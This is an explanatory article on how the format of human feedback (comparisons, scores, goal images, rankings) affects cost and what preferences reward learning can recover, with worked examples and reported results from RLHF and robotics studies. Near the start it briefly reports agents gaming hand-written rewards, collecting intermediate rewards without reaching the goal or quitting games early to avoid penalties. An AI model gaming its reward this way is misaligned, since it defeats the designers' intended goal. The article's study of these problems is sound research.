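# Restricting the form of human feedback: what it saves and which preferences it loses

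## Feedback formats and how to measure their cost and reach

Many AI systems learn what people want from human feedback. A person may pick the better of two attempts at a task, score an attempt, push a robot's arm onto another path, or point to a picture of the finished job. The feedback format is the set of responses the person may give. Designers usually keep this set small so that responses are quick to give and easy to turn into training data, but this leaves people unable to express some of their preferences.

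### From human answers to behaviour

These formats are used in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. Each attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the system goes through and actions it takes. A reward function assigns a number to each step or outcome. The policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward.

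Writing a good reward function by hand is difficult. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. The alternative is to ask people about the system's behaviour and fit a reward function to their answers. The fitted function is called a reward model, and training a policy on it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

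In a hypothetical example, a robot has to carry a hot cup to a person at a desk, and a laptop is in the way. The person values the four possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | What the robot does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delivers the cup by going round the laptop | 10 |
| B | Delivers the cup over the laptop, without a spill | 6 |
| C | Does not deliver the cup | 0 |
| D | Spills on the laptop | −100 |

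The robot is not given these numbers, so it has to infer them, or close enough approximations, from the answers the format allows.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) applies the same vocabulary to language models. The prompt is the state, the reply is the action, and the policy is the model's probability of giving each reply. In the standard procedure, developers first train the model to imitate replies written by people. They then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies. Finally, they train the policy to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

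Human answers are no longer the only source of rewards. Some rewards now come from other AI models, and some from automatic checks, for example against the known solution of a mathematics problem. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also describes rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge assesses and a formula combines into one number. The paper points out that checking correctness does not determine what else to reward, such as style or length, or by how much. People still answer some questions directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers, next to safety evaluation and adversarial testing. An AI judge that replaces a person still has to return a pick, a score or a checklist, so the choice of format remains.

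### One formula for every format

Pressing an off switch and ranking four essays look like very different acts. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed to read both, and most other kinds of feedback, as a choice from a set of options. The probability that the person picks option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. C is that set of options. The symbol ψ (psi) is the grounding function, which translates an option into the trajectory it stands for, and r is the person's reward function, so r(ψ(c)) is the reward of what the option stands for. The coefficient β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choice settles on the best option. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. If an option stands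 for a spread of possible trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

Much of the work in treating feedback as a choice is translating each option into the trajectories it stands for. When a person compares two attempts, the options are already trajectories. With an off switch, the person can press it or do nothing. Pressing stands for the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for whatever the robot was about to do. A press therefore becomes a comparison between two trajectories, although the person never saw them side by side. A person who demonstrates a task chooses from every trajectory they could have shown, a set too large to list. The instruction "Avoid the rug" stands for all the trajectories that stay off the rug. Praise stands for what the robot did and blame for what the person had expected instead, since people tend to reward a robot relative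 to their expectations.

In the cup example, if β is 0.1 and the person chooses between A and B, they pick A about 60 per cent of the time. If β is 1, they pick A 98 per cent of the time. If they choose among all four outcomes with β at 0.1, they pick A 49 per cent of the time, B 33 per cent, C 18 per cent, and the spill less than once in 100,000 choices.

A learner uses the formula in reverse, starting with many candidate reward functions and giving more weight to those under which the observed answer was likely. Its assumptions about the set of options and about β can both be wrong. When nobody lists the options, the learner has to guess what the person could have done instead, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong inferences. Many systems use one fixed β, yet demonstrating a task may be much harder than comparing two attempts at it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues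 (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue for estimating β separately for each format. They show that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low, because a learner with too high a β treats people's mistakes as evidence of what they want.

### Queries, bits and seconds

Feedback described as "cheap" may require few queries, carry few bits of information, or take few seconds of people's time. Queries are the usual measure, where a query is one question put to a person together with the options shown. An answer picked from N options carries at most log₂ N bits. The maximum is one bit for a yes or no, two for the best of four, and about 4.6 for a full ranking of four, which has 24 possible orders. An answer carries the maximum only if all the options were equally likely beforehand. For example, asking the owner of the laptop to choose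 between A and D yields almost no information, because everybody already knows the answer.

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for all three on a single task, teaching a program to tell words with positive connotations from those with negative ones. In the simplest format, the person labels one word as positive or negative. In a richer one, the person picks the most positive (or most negative) of four words and labels it. In the richest, the person ranks four words and marks where the positive ones end. The program chose which words to ask about so that it would learn as much as possible from each answer.

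| Query | Possible answers | Bits, at most | Seconds per answer | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick one of four and label it | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four and mark the divide | 120 | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

The last column multiplies the two before it to give total human time. Picking takes slightly less time overall than ranking, which needs fewer than half as many queries but takes much longer per query. Multiplying queries by the ceiling in bits puts all three formats between roughly 1,300 and 1,400 bits. Ceilings are not measured information, so the near-tie may be partly luck, but it suggests that the richer formats mostly packed a similar amount of information into fewer, longer answers. They save time because people repeat the fixed effort of reading and responding less often.

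The totals of 51 and 55 minutes are estimates. The query counts come from simulated annotators, whose answers a program drew from the distribution of real people's word ratings. The time per query comes from a model fitted to paid participants, 83 for picking and 63 for ranking. The totals leave out fatigue, which would probably hurt ranking most. How the formats compare also depends on the length of the list and the screen design. Picking from ten words reduced error faster per query than picking from three, but more slowly per second. With the interface that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested, ranking ten words was predicted to yield the most information per second, but under a different assumption about response times, picking one of two was.

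Kaufmann and colleagues report from work on language tasks that when a person must read a long text before judging, a larger set of options spreads that reading over more judgements. If a designer knows how much effort each format takes, the system can choose a format for each query. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) bases this choice on the information expected from a format, the effort it requires from the person, and the chance that the person will answer in that format.

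None of these measures includes the system's own practice. In the usual RLHF loop, the system makes some attempts, people answer queries about a few of them, the reward model changes, and the system practises against the new reward model before the next round of queries. Nobody has to judge these practice attempts, which is one reason the system can learn a lot from a small number of answers. But practice takes computing time in a simulator and wears out motors in a laboratory, and a robot practising with a hot cup may spill it on a laptop. Some of the practice is also wasted, because the reward model keeps changing while the policy is learning from it. A result such as "learned from a hundred answers" therefore means little without the number of attempts the system made between queries.

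### What a format can tell apart

Feedback formats differ in expressiveness as well as cost. Expressiveness is the range of preferences a format can tell apart given unlimited answers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) define it exactly in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For a given format, let f map a reward function to all the data a learner could ever collect from a person with that reward function. Two reward functions R1 and R2 are indistinguishable in that format if f(R1) = f(R2). More queries cannot distinguish them, because both produce the same answers. Which one the learner ends up with therefore depends on the learning algorithm and not on the person's answers.

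Often this confusion does not matter. Suppose we use the learned reward only to find the best policy, and let g(R) be the best policy under the reward R. The confusion is harmless if every pair of rewards with f(R1) = f(R2) also has g(R1) = g(R2). In the cup example, adding 5 to all four rewards changes neither the comparisons between them nor the robot's best choice.

Suppose the person ranks the four outcomes without error. The true reward function, R1, assigns them 10, 6, 0 and −100. R2 is the same except that a spill is worth −1. Both give the order A, B, C, D, so the ranking cannot distinguish them. While the robot can go round the laptop, A is the best choice under both, and using R2 does no harm. Then someone leaves a chair in the way, and the only route left passes over the laptop, with a one in ten chance of a spill. That trip is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6 under R1, so the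 robot should stay where it is, but 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 1 = 5.3 under R2, so it sets off. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that an order alone is not enough where outcomes depend on chance, though the pattern of people's errors can reveal more than the order does.

So whether a confusion is harmless depends on both the feedback format and where the robot will work. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be severe when rewards may depend on the state an action leads to. Many kinds of data, including perfect knowledge of how a person would act, place no constraint on an action's average reward in a new environment wherever the action's effects differ from those in the old one.

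Expressiveness also depends on the whole set of questions a designer can ask, not on the number of bits in each answer. If a designer offers a person a choice between C and a gamble that gives B with 90% probability and D otherwise, the one-bit answer separates R1 from R2. A one-bit answer to a well-chosen question can separate more rewards than a long ranking of poorly chosen options. Combining formats can also help. If each of two formats separates some rewards that the other cannot, using both separates more than using either alone.

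### Three ways to lose a preference

The definition assumes unlimited answers and a learner with a correct model of the person. Real projects have neither, and a preference can be lost at three different points.

The format may not include any answer that expresses the person's preference. If the person may report only whether the cup arrived, A and B get the same report, and the person can't express the wish to keep hot drinks away from the laptop. In the formula, the problem is in the set of options C or in what those options stand for. Repeating the question doesn't help, so the designer has to allow other answers or ask about other things.

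Information can also be lost after the person has answered. Some comparison experiments let people mark two attempts as incomparable but then, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, leave that query out of the data. The reward model is therefore fitted without that answer, which perhaps meant that each attempt was bad in its own way. This loss can be the easiest to repair, because developers who kept the original answers can fit a better model to them without collecting more feedback.

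The last possibility is that people can state the preference, but unreliably. Scores are the standard example. The owner of the laptop can write 10, 6, 0 and −100 on a form, but a score given to one attempt in isolation has no fixed point of reference, and the same person may write 7, 7, 0 and −20 the next morning. The formula represents this inconsistency as a low β. Random slips average out over enough queries, though this takes more human time. A steady bias, such as never using the bottom of the scale, remains however many queries are asked. Scores can in principle express more than comparisons, but with a limited budget and an inconsistent rater, the learner may still learn more from comparisons.

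## Choosing a goal state: a robot hand trained with ten answers

In this feedback format, every allowed answer is a goal state, the situation the person wants at the end of an attempt. Someone who wants a valve turned can point to a picture of the turned valve, and the robot has to learn how to turn it. The format is narrow, but a robot can learn a task from very few answers. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained a robot hand with nine joints to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using ten answers from a person and no hand-written reward.

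A goal alone is a poor training signal. Suppose the robot receives −1 for every step until the valve is in place and 0 afterwards. Until it first succeeds, it receives −1 whatever it does, so a near miss gets the same reward as doing nothing. Engineers usually add a hint to the reward, such as the angle the valve still has to turn, but each task needs its own hint, and the angle is hard to measure from camera images. Hartikainen and colleagues had the robot learn the hint from its own practice.

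### Learning how far away the goal is

The hint is a dynamical distance: the number of time steps the current policy takes, on average, to get from one state to another. The robot needs no human answers to learn it, because each attempt supplies thousands of examples. If one state occurred at step 40 of an attempt and another at step 100, the distance between them was 60. A neural network takes a pair of states and predicts the number of steps. Training reduces the squared error

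½ · (d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))²

over many pairs, where sᵢ is the state at step i and sⱼ is a later state in the same attempt. The pairs come from recent attempts, since a clumsy policy needs more steps than a practised one.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot makes an attempt with its current policy and stores it.
2. It updates the distance network.
3. It takes as its goal g the end state that the person picked most recently.
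4. It updates the policy, with −d(s, g) as the reward for being in state s.

Every so often, the person looks at the final states of the last few attempts and picks the one closest to what they want. The goal is therefore always a state the robot has already reached. The robot finds new states by moving quickly to the current goal and then acting at random for the last tenth of each attempt, which occasionally turns the valve a little further. The person picks that state at the next query, and the random actions then start from the new position. Most of the answers move the search along, and only the last one sets the robot's final goal.

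Adding up the distance over the whole attempt discourages risky shortcuts that the robot might take if it simply moved to whichever state was nearest the goal. The network learns only from pairs of states in the same attempt, so an attempt that never reached the goal doesn't affect the learned distance to that goal. Hartikainen and colleagues give the example of a two-step route that sometimes fails permanently and a three-step route that always works. The short route has a distance of 2 however often it fails, so a robot that considered only the distance would take it every time. Under the summed penalty, the short route becomes less attractive because a robot that ends up far from the goal is penalized at every later step. Even so, a failure counts only as lost time. In the cup example, the penalty for a spill on the laptop would reflect the steps the robot needs to recover, but not the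 −100.

### Ten answers in eight hours

The robot hand practised for eight hours, and the person answered all ten queries in the first four. A query came every 10,000 time steps, or every 24 minutes. Each attempt lasted up to 200 steps, so the robot made about 50 attempts between queries. The person saw the final images of the ten latest attempts next to the current goal and typed the number of the best of the eleven. Each answer therefore carries at most 3.46 bits, and all ten together carry less than 35 bits.

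By the end of training, the hand turned the valve about as accurately as one trained with the same learning algorithm on a hand-designed reward. It also matched a hand trained with VICE (variational inverse control with events), which trains a classifier to recognise images of the finished task and rewards the robot for reaching states that look like them. VICE needed 20 goal images before training started. For each image, a person has to arrange the scene by hand and photograph it.

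Hartikainen and colleagues argue that picking goals is less work, since a person can do it remotely by pressing a button. That is plausible, but they report no timings for either method. The person who picks goals also has to be available for four hours to give ten short answers, whereas with VICE the person's work is finished before the robot starts.

### Where the saving came from

Hartikainen and colleagues also used four simulated tasks to test their method against the one that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, which learns from comparisons between pairs of clips. The one-legged Hopper, the running HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant each have to move forward, and in the fourth task a cart has to balance a pole. A program answered in place of a person, always picking the end state that was furthest forward among the last five attempts.

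Goal picking used 100 queries on each movement task, and the comparison method used 750. Picking goals led to faster learning and a better final result on every task except Hopper, though the Ant run was still in progress when the paper was submitted. Balancing took one query, because the pole starts in the position it should keep.

The saving looks smaller in bits. A choice among five states carries at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so 100 queries carry up to 232 bits, while 750 choices between two clips carry up to 750. The ratio of these maximums is 3.2, compared with 7.5 for the number of queries. The older method may also have needed fewer than the 750 comparisons the experimenters supplied. No humans took part, so the saving in human time is unknown, but five still images are probably quicker to judge than two clips.

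The two methods differed in their learning algorithms as well as their feedback format. Goal picking used soft actor-critic, which reuses old attempts. The comparison method used an algorithm that learns only from new attempts, which Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge is less efficient. That alone could explain much of the difference in learning speed.

The learned distance also mattered a lot. On a simulated version of the valve task, Hartikainen and colleagues kept the picked goals but changed how the robot turned them into a reward.

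| How the robot uses the picked goal | Learning from joint and valve positions | Learning from images |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distance, added up over the attempt | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| −1 for every step until it reaches the goal | Succeeds | Fails |
| Learned distance, minimised greedily | Fails | Fails |
| Distance learned by Q-learning, which updates each estimate from later estimates | Fails | Fails |

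All four rows use the same feedback format, but only one works from images. Hartikainen and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the greedy version fails even in simulators with no randomness. In another experiment, they removed the human answers and had the robot choose the known state furthest from the start as its goal. Simulated robots still learned to run and to balance the pole, so on the movement tasks the answers may have supplied little more than which direction to run.

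Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues kept comparisons as the form of feedback, but also had the robot learn how its actions change its surroundings. Their paper, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, reports a tenfold gain in sample efficiency, which would reduce 750 comparisons to 75.

Part of the saving in human answers still came from restricting them to goal states. When the answer is a state, the distance to that state is a complete reward, so the robot can start practising at once without needing more answers. A comparison between two clips could reflect speed, smoothness, safety or anything else in them, so the learner needs more answers to find out which. Measuring the restriction's separate contribution would require giving the comparison method the same learning algorithm and the same knowledge of distances, and Hartikainen and colleagues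 did not run that experiment.

### What an end state leaves out

In the cup example, outcomes A (round the laptop) and B (over it without a spill) end in the same picture, so choosing a goal state cannot express a preference between them. Hartikainen and colleagues prove that dynamical distance learning converges to the shortest path to the goal when actions have no random effects. Each new policy never needs more steps than the last one from any state, and if it needs the same number from every state, no shorter path exists. If the way over the laptop is shorter, the robot will therefore learn B. A designer could give some steps more weight than others, for example to save energy, but the person picking pictures could not ask for this.

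In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tested how well an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could compare pairs of attempts at simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing a ball into a goal. When two attempts ended in nearly identical states, the judge's choices from the final images alone matched the task's true reward 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Drawing the path of the robot's gripper onto each final image raised agreement to 84 per cent. The judge was still picking between two images, so the improvement came entirely from what it could see. These figures leave out pairs on which the judge had no preference. Human judges might do better or worse, although Singh and colleagues note that people also struggle to compare attempts that end so similarly.

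Even with a better picture, a person who may only name a goal cannot express some preferences. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) prove in *Goals vs. Rewards* that some behaviour is optimal for a reward function but for no goal. Their proof can be illustrated by a robot that takes three actions to get from one situation to another when one would have been enough. The robot would have reached any later goal sooner without the detour, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan never produces this behaviour. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes all behaviour optimal, including the detour. This completes the proof, but such a reward function is useless in practice because it doesn't favour any behaviour over another.

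If the reward function may assign a number to every combination of state and action, it can give 0 to each step of the desired detour and −1 to any other step. The detour is then the only best behaviour, provided it never passes through the same state twice, and the detour round the laptop meets this condition. Rani and colleagues also show how to turn any goal into a reward. The robot is rewarded only for stopping in a goal state, and the reward is smaller the later it stops. Rewards can therefore express every preference that goals can, as well as some that goals cannot.

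A photograph of the goal state shows neither the route nor the manner of the action. A robot that sets the cup down gently and one that bangs it on the desk can produce identical photographs. Even the drawn path shows little about speed or force.

A goal image can account for some side effects, because everything it shows is part of the goal. The valve robot's goal was a whole image of 3,072 numbers, so a broken part in view of the camera would have counted as distance from the goal. The resting position of the fingers counted too, and the person had no way to say that only the valve mattered. Earlier systems avoided this problem by having a designer define the goal with a few numbers, such as an object's position, but such a goal can miss even visible damage. Both kinds of goal miss harm outside the camera's view and harm that leaves no trace, such as carrying a hot cup close to a child's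 face.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, point out that a system trained by reinforcement learning ignores anything its reward omits. They propose inferring some of the missing preferences from the state of the room before the robot starts, since people have already arranged it to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been walking around it. This method might protect the laptop, but the room's appearance doesn't show how close people like hot drinks to pass.

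Some behaviours have no end state to pick. Hartikainen and colleagues concede that running does not fit their method directly. They treat it as trying to get as far as possible within the time limit, which works when further is always better. It wouldn't work for patrolling a building or walking at a companion's pace. The 2017 comparison method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which starts and ends with the robot standing up, so standing still would satisfy the same goal.

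### When people write the goals themselves

Even if goals express less than rewards, they might be easier to get right. Rani and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. The tasks were simple and involved no chance. A robot moves a suitcase, a robot arm stacks blocks, and a self-driving car collects a passenger and charges its battery. Each task had six or seven true-or-false facts and four or five actions.

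In the main specification study, 15 people watched a video of each task and tried to describe an objective that would produce the same behaviour. Everyone used two formats. They gave a goal by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and a reward function by filling in a table of scores for taking a particular action while a particular fact was true. Rani and colleagues then checked the goals against the correct list and computed the behaviour that each table would lead to.

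| Version of the study | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, three tasks | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that stop being true, three tasks | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts only, suitcase task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Goals scored low in the main study because people listed facts that were true halfway through the video but not at the end. For example, they included "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal although the robot puts the suitcase down, which makes the goal impossible to reach. About three quarters of the wrong goals contained facts that did not belong there, and hardly any were wrong only because something was missing. Rani and colleagues had expected people to list too few facts instead. Once the videos highlighted each fact as it became false, the two formats differed by only one answer, in a test with five people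 and 15 answers per format.

People took 82 seconds on average with goals and 149 with reward functions. They also rated the work with goals as lighter, at 9.4 against 12.7 on a scale from 0 to 20. Both differences were statistically significant, and 13 of the 15 participants found goals easier. But goals took longer per correct answer in the main study. Dividing the average time by the share of correct answers gives about 460 seconds for a correct goal and about 320 for a correct reward function. At the accuracy of the study with highlighted facts, and assuming the times stayed the same, a correct goal would take about 110 seconds and a correct reward function about 220.

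A separate group of 15 people did the reverse task. They read a goal or a table of scores and chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They were right 93 per cent of the time with goals and 91 per cent with scores, with no significant difference in time or workload. Most still said goals made the behaviour easier to predict.

Rani and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the tasks were small enough that people could go through every fact one by one. A table of scores for a real kitchen would be far longer. The common mistake is still informative. After watching a whole sequence of events, many people tried to describe all of it in a format that has room only for the end. Picking a photograph prevents this mistake by giving people no way to mention the intermediate steps, since no photograph shows the robot both holding the suitcase and having put it down.

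### Using answers only to guide the search

In the valve experiment, the answers both directed the robot's search and set its objective, so a careless last pick would have left the hand practising the wrong position for hours. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) separates the two functions in a method called Human Guided Exploration. The goal is fixed in advance, and people see two states the robot has reached and say which is closer to that goal, or skip the question.

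A network learns a distance score from these answers through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of picking one option over another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. To choose where to explore next, the robot draws at random from the states it has visited, favouring those the network scores as close to the goal. It travels to the chosen state and acts at random from there.

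The human answers only guide where the robot explores. The policy learns by imitating the robot's own attempts, each labelled afterwards with the goal it reached. If the robot was trying to reach the stove and ended up at the sink, the attempt becomes a correct example of how to reach the sink. The example is valid whatever led the robot there, so wrong answers waste time by sending the robot to unhelpful places but do not change what it is learning to do. When Torne and colleagues added large amounts of noise to simulated answers, the robot needed more steps but still learned the task.

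This tolerance allows a designer to collect answers from almost anyone. Torne and colleagues asked 109 people they knew, in 13 countries, to help a simulated robot open a slider, a microwave and a cabinet in a kitchen. These people gave 2,678 answers in about three hours altogether, spending less than four seconds on each. The robot learned better from their answers than from the answers a program usually supplied. A real robot that had first been given five demonstrations learned to pick up and place objects from about 130 answers and at least 20 hours of practice. It learned to draw the letter U from 150 answers in six hours.

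In a simulated comparison, the method also needed about half as many answers as dynamical distance learning. A picked goal helps only until the robot reaches it, whereas the learned score also applies to states that nobody has judged yet. In a simulated four-room maze, asking more often reduced the amount of practice the robot needed but increased the number of answers. Torne and colleagues suggest asking rarely in simulation, where practice is plentiful, and often on a real robot.

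The protection against mistakes also limits what people can express. A person who wants the cup to go round the laptop might call the states on the long way "closer" to steer the robot there. The method treats this like any other wrong answer, and the robot can still learn the short way if its random exploration finds it. Because the answers cannot change the objective, people cannot use them to correct a badly chosen goal or to object to a dangerous route. This hardly matters for a task like stacking blocks, but if a robot shares a room with people, somebody has to build every safety requirement into the system before the questions start.

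### Steps to go in newer robots

Researchers have since used distances measured in time steps with much larger models. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) start with a model trained on images and text from the web. They train it on demonstrations of robot tasks to imitate the actions and predict how many steps remain until the goal. The robot then practises on its own. Its reward for an action is the drop in the predicted number of steps remaining, and an attempt ends when the prediction is close to zero. One person can watch several robots and stop an attempt that has gone wrong.

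In one set of tasks, spending 10 per cent more robot time on such practice raised the success rate from 45 to 75 per cent, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60 per cent. Nobody picks anything during practice, so the improvement comes from the learned distance.

A toy example from the same paper shows how route preferences can be lost. A point moves across a plane, and every demonstration visits five waypoints before heading for the target. The policy makes the same detours after imitation alone, but goes almost straight to the target after practice. Ghasemipour and colleagues consider this a success because they added the detours as deliberate flaws. But if a person had taken a detour to avoid something, the same training would have removed it too. The reward favours states from which the demonstrator usually did well, which keeps the robot near familiar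 situations, but in this example that was not enough to preserve the route.

*RoboStep* (2026) brings back intermediate steps by replacing the single measure of progress with an ordered list of steps. One AI model writes the list from the task description, with a separate reward function for each step. While the robot practises, a second model judges from camera images whether the current step is complete. If it is, the robot receives a one-time bonus and training moves to the next reward function. A list like this can express part of a route, such as going to the far side of the desk before handing over the cup. However, the description has to mention that step or the first model has to add it, and the person still cannot comment on what the robot does between steps.

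## Comparing two behaviours: simulated robots and Atari games

A person comparing two video clips can judge both a robot's end state and how the robot reached it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made such comparisons a practical way to train neural networks. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts at much simpler tasks. By using clips of one to two seconds instead, Christiano and colleagues could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as those researchers, in less than ten times the human time.

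### Asking and training at the same time

The person sees two clips and chooses one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The system practises, collects comparisons and updates the reward model, as in the usual RLHF loop, but does all three in parallel. The reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to every step.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these numbers into a predicted answer. If r(σ) is the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip σ (sigma), the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

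P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(r(σ₁)) / [exp(r(σ₁)) + exp(r(σ₂))]

This is the general choice formula with two options and β set to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The reward model trains by minimising

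−Σ [μ₁ · log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ · log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)]

over the pairs people have judged. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. A tie sets both to 0.5, which pulls the two sums together. Suppose the reward model gave clip 1 a 73 per cent chance. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is 0.31, and if they pick clip 2, it is 1.31, so a surprising answer changes the reward model more.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. They also trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, averaged the models' predictions, and asked people about the pairs of clips for which their predictions differed most.

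People have to keep answering questions throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, the reward model sometimes learned only part of what mattered in Pong. The system then avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to endless rallies.

### Results on robots and games

The main experiments used tasks with a known reward, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the system and used only to check the results. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human answers per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Paid contractors gave most of the answers, taking three to five seconds for each.

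In other runs, a program answered instead of people, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on the four-legged Ant, where they did better. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright. The human results come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little.

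The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human answers per game. On BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 answers from the program matched or came close to training on the real score. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it never did as well as training on the real score, although the system still improved a lot. In Qbert, the program's answers eventually worked, but the system trained on human answers couldn't get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human answers led to better play than training on the real score with the same kind of algorithm. A player who acts at random rarely overtakes a car, so the real score gives little guidance at first, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

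Most of the saving came from the reward model. In an Atari run, people judged clips covering about 275,000 of the 50 million steps of practice, or roughly half a per cent, and the reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimate that this cuts the behaviour people have to judge by a factor of about a thousand. They put the labour for 5,000 answers at about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for the same run at about $25. At those prices, halving the number of answers would have saved less than a third of the total cost.

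Clip length also affected how much human effort was needed. The reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand what was happening, and beyond that their time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for the shortest clips for which this proportional growth held. With single frames instead of clips, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results on the robot tasks.

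These experiments mostly tested whether people could pass on a preference that somebody had already written down. For the one-legged Hopper, the instructions put movement to the right first and used height to break ties. The original robot tasks also penalised large torques (turning forces in the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people can't see torque in a video. Someone worried about worn-out motors could not have expressed that concern by choosing between clips.

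### Teaching a backflip

Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours for which they had no reward function, answering the queries themselves. After 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give, the Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. A picture of the goal could not have conveyed what they wanted, but a person comparing two clips can choose the one in which the robot rotates further, long before it manages a complete flip. The reward model can then assign reward to the moments in mid-air.

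Two other behaviours also depended on what happened along the way. With 800 answers, the simulated HalfCheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an agent playing Enduro learned to keep its car level with other cars for much of the race, though changes in the background confused it.

A comparison can convey preferences that this kind of reward model can't represent. The model scores each step separately (in the games, based on the last four frames) and adds up the scores. Suppose a person prefers clips in which a kitchen robot washes its gripper before handling food. If the camera can't show whether the gripper is clean, washing before and washing after get the same total. Christiano and colleagues mention that a reward model could look at the whole sequence instead, but they did not build one.

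### What unlimited comparisons determine

Suppose a person answered every possible comparison as many times as the learner wanted. Skalse and colleagues work out what the learner would then know about the reward function. If the person's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the learner can run the formula backwards and calculate the difference in reward from how often the person picks each clip:

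r(σ₁) − r(σ₂) = (1/β) · log[P / (1 − P)]

In the cup example, a person with β = 0.1 chooses A (round the laptop) over B (over it without a spill) about 60 per cent of the time. Putting 0.6 into the formula gives a reward difference of about 4, which matches the rewards of 10 and 6.

If the person may compare stretches of behaviour of any length, including a single step against nothing at all, their answers determine the reward of every step that is possible in that environment. If they may only compare complete attempts, the learner can still move reward from one step to another without changing any answer. It can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s′, where γ (gamma) is the factor that discounts later rewards and Φ (phi) is any function that has the same value in all starting states. Over a complete attempt, the intermediate terms cancel, so every attempt's total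 changes by the same amount. The remaining uncertainty about the reward therefore doesn't affect which policy is best.

If a person never makes mistakes, their comparisons reveal only how they rank the behaviours. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number changes neither that ranking nor the best policy. But in some environments, the learner can also rescale the rewards unevenly without changing the ranking, which is why a ranking could not distinguish a spill worth −100 from one worth −1.

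Mistakes are least informative about the worst outcomes. With β at 0.1, a person choosing between C (no delivery) and D (the spill) would pick the spill by mistake about once in 22,000 answers. If the spill were worth −200 instead of −100, this would happen about once in 500 million answers. No experiment could measure that difference, and if a tenth of all answers are random, it disappears. The learner could still work out the size of the loss in smaller steps, but only if somebody produced clips of lesser accidents. It could then compare, for example, no spill with a few drops on the desk, and the drops with a wet keyboard.

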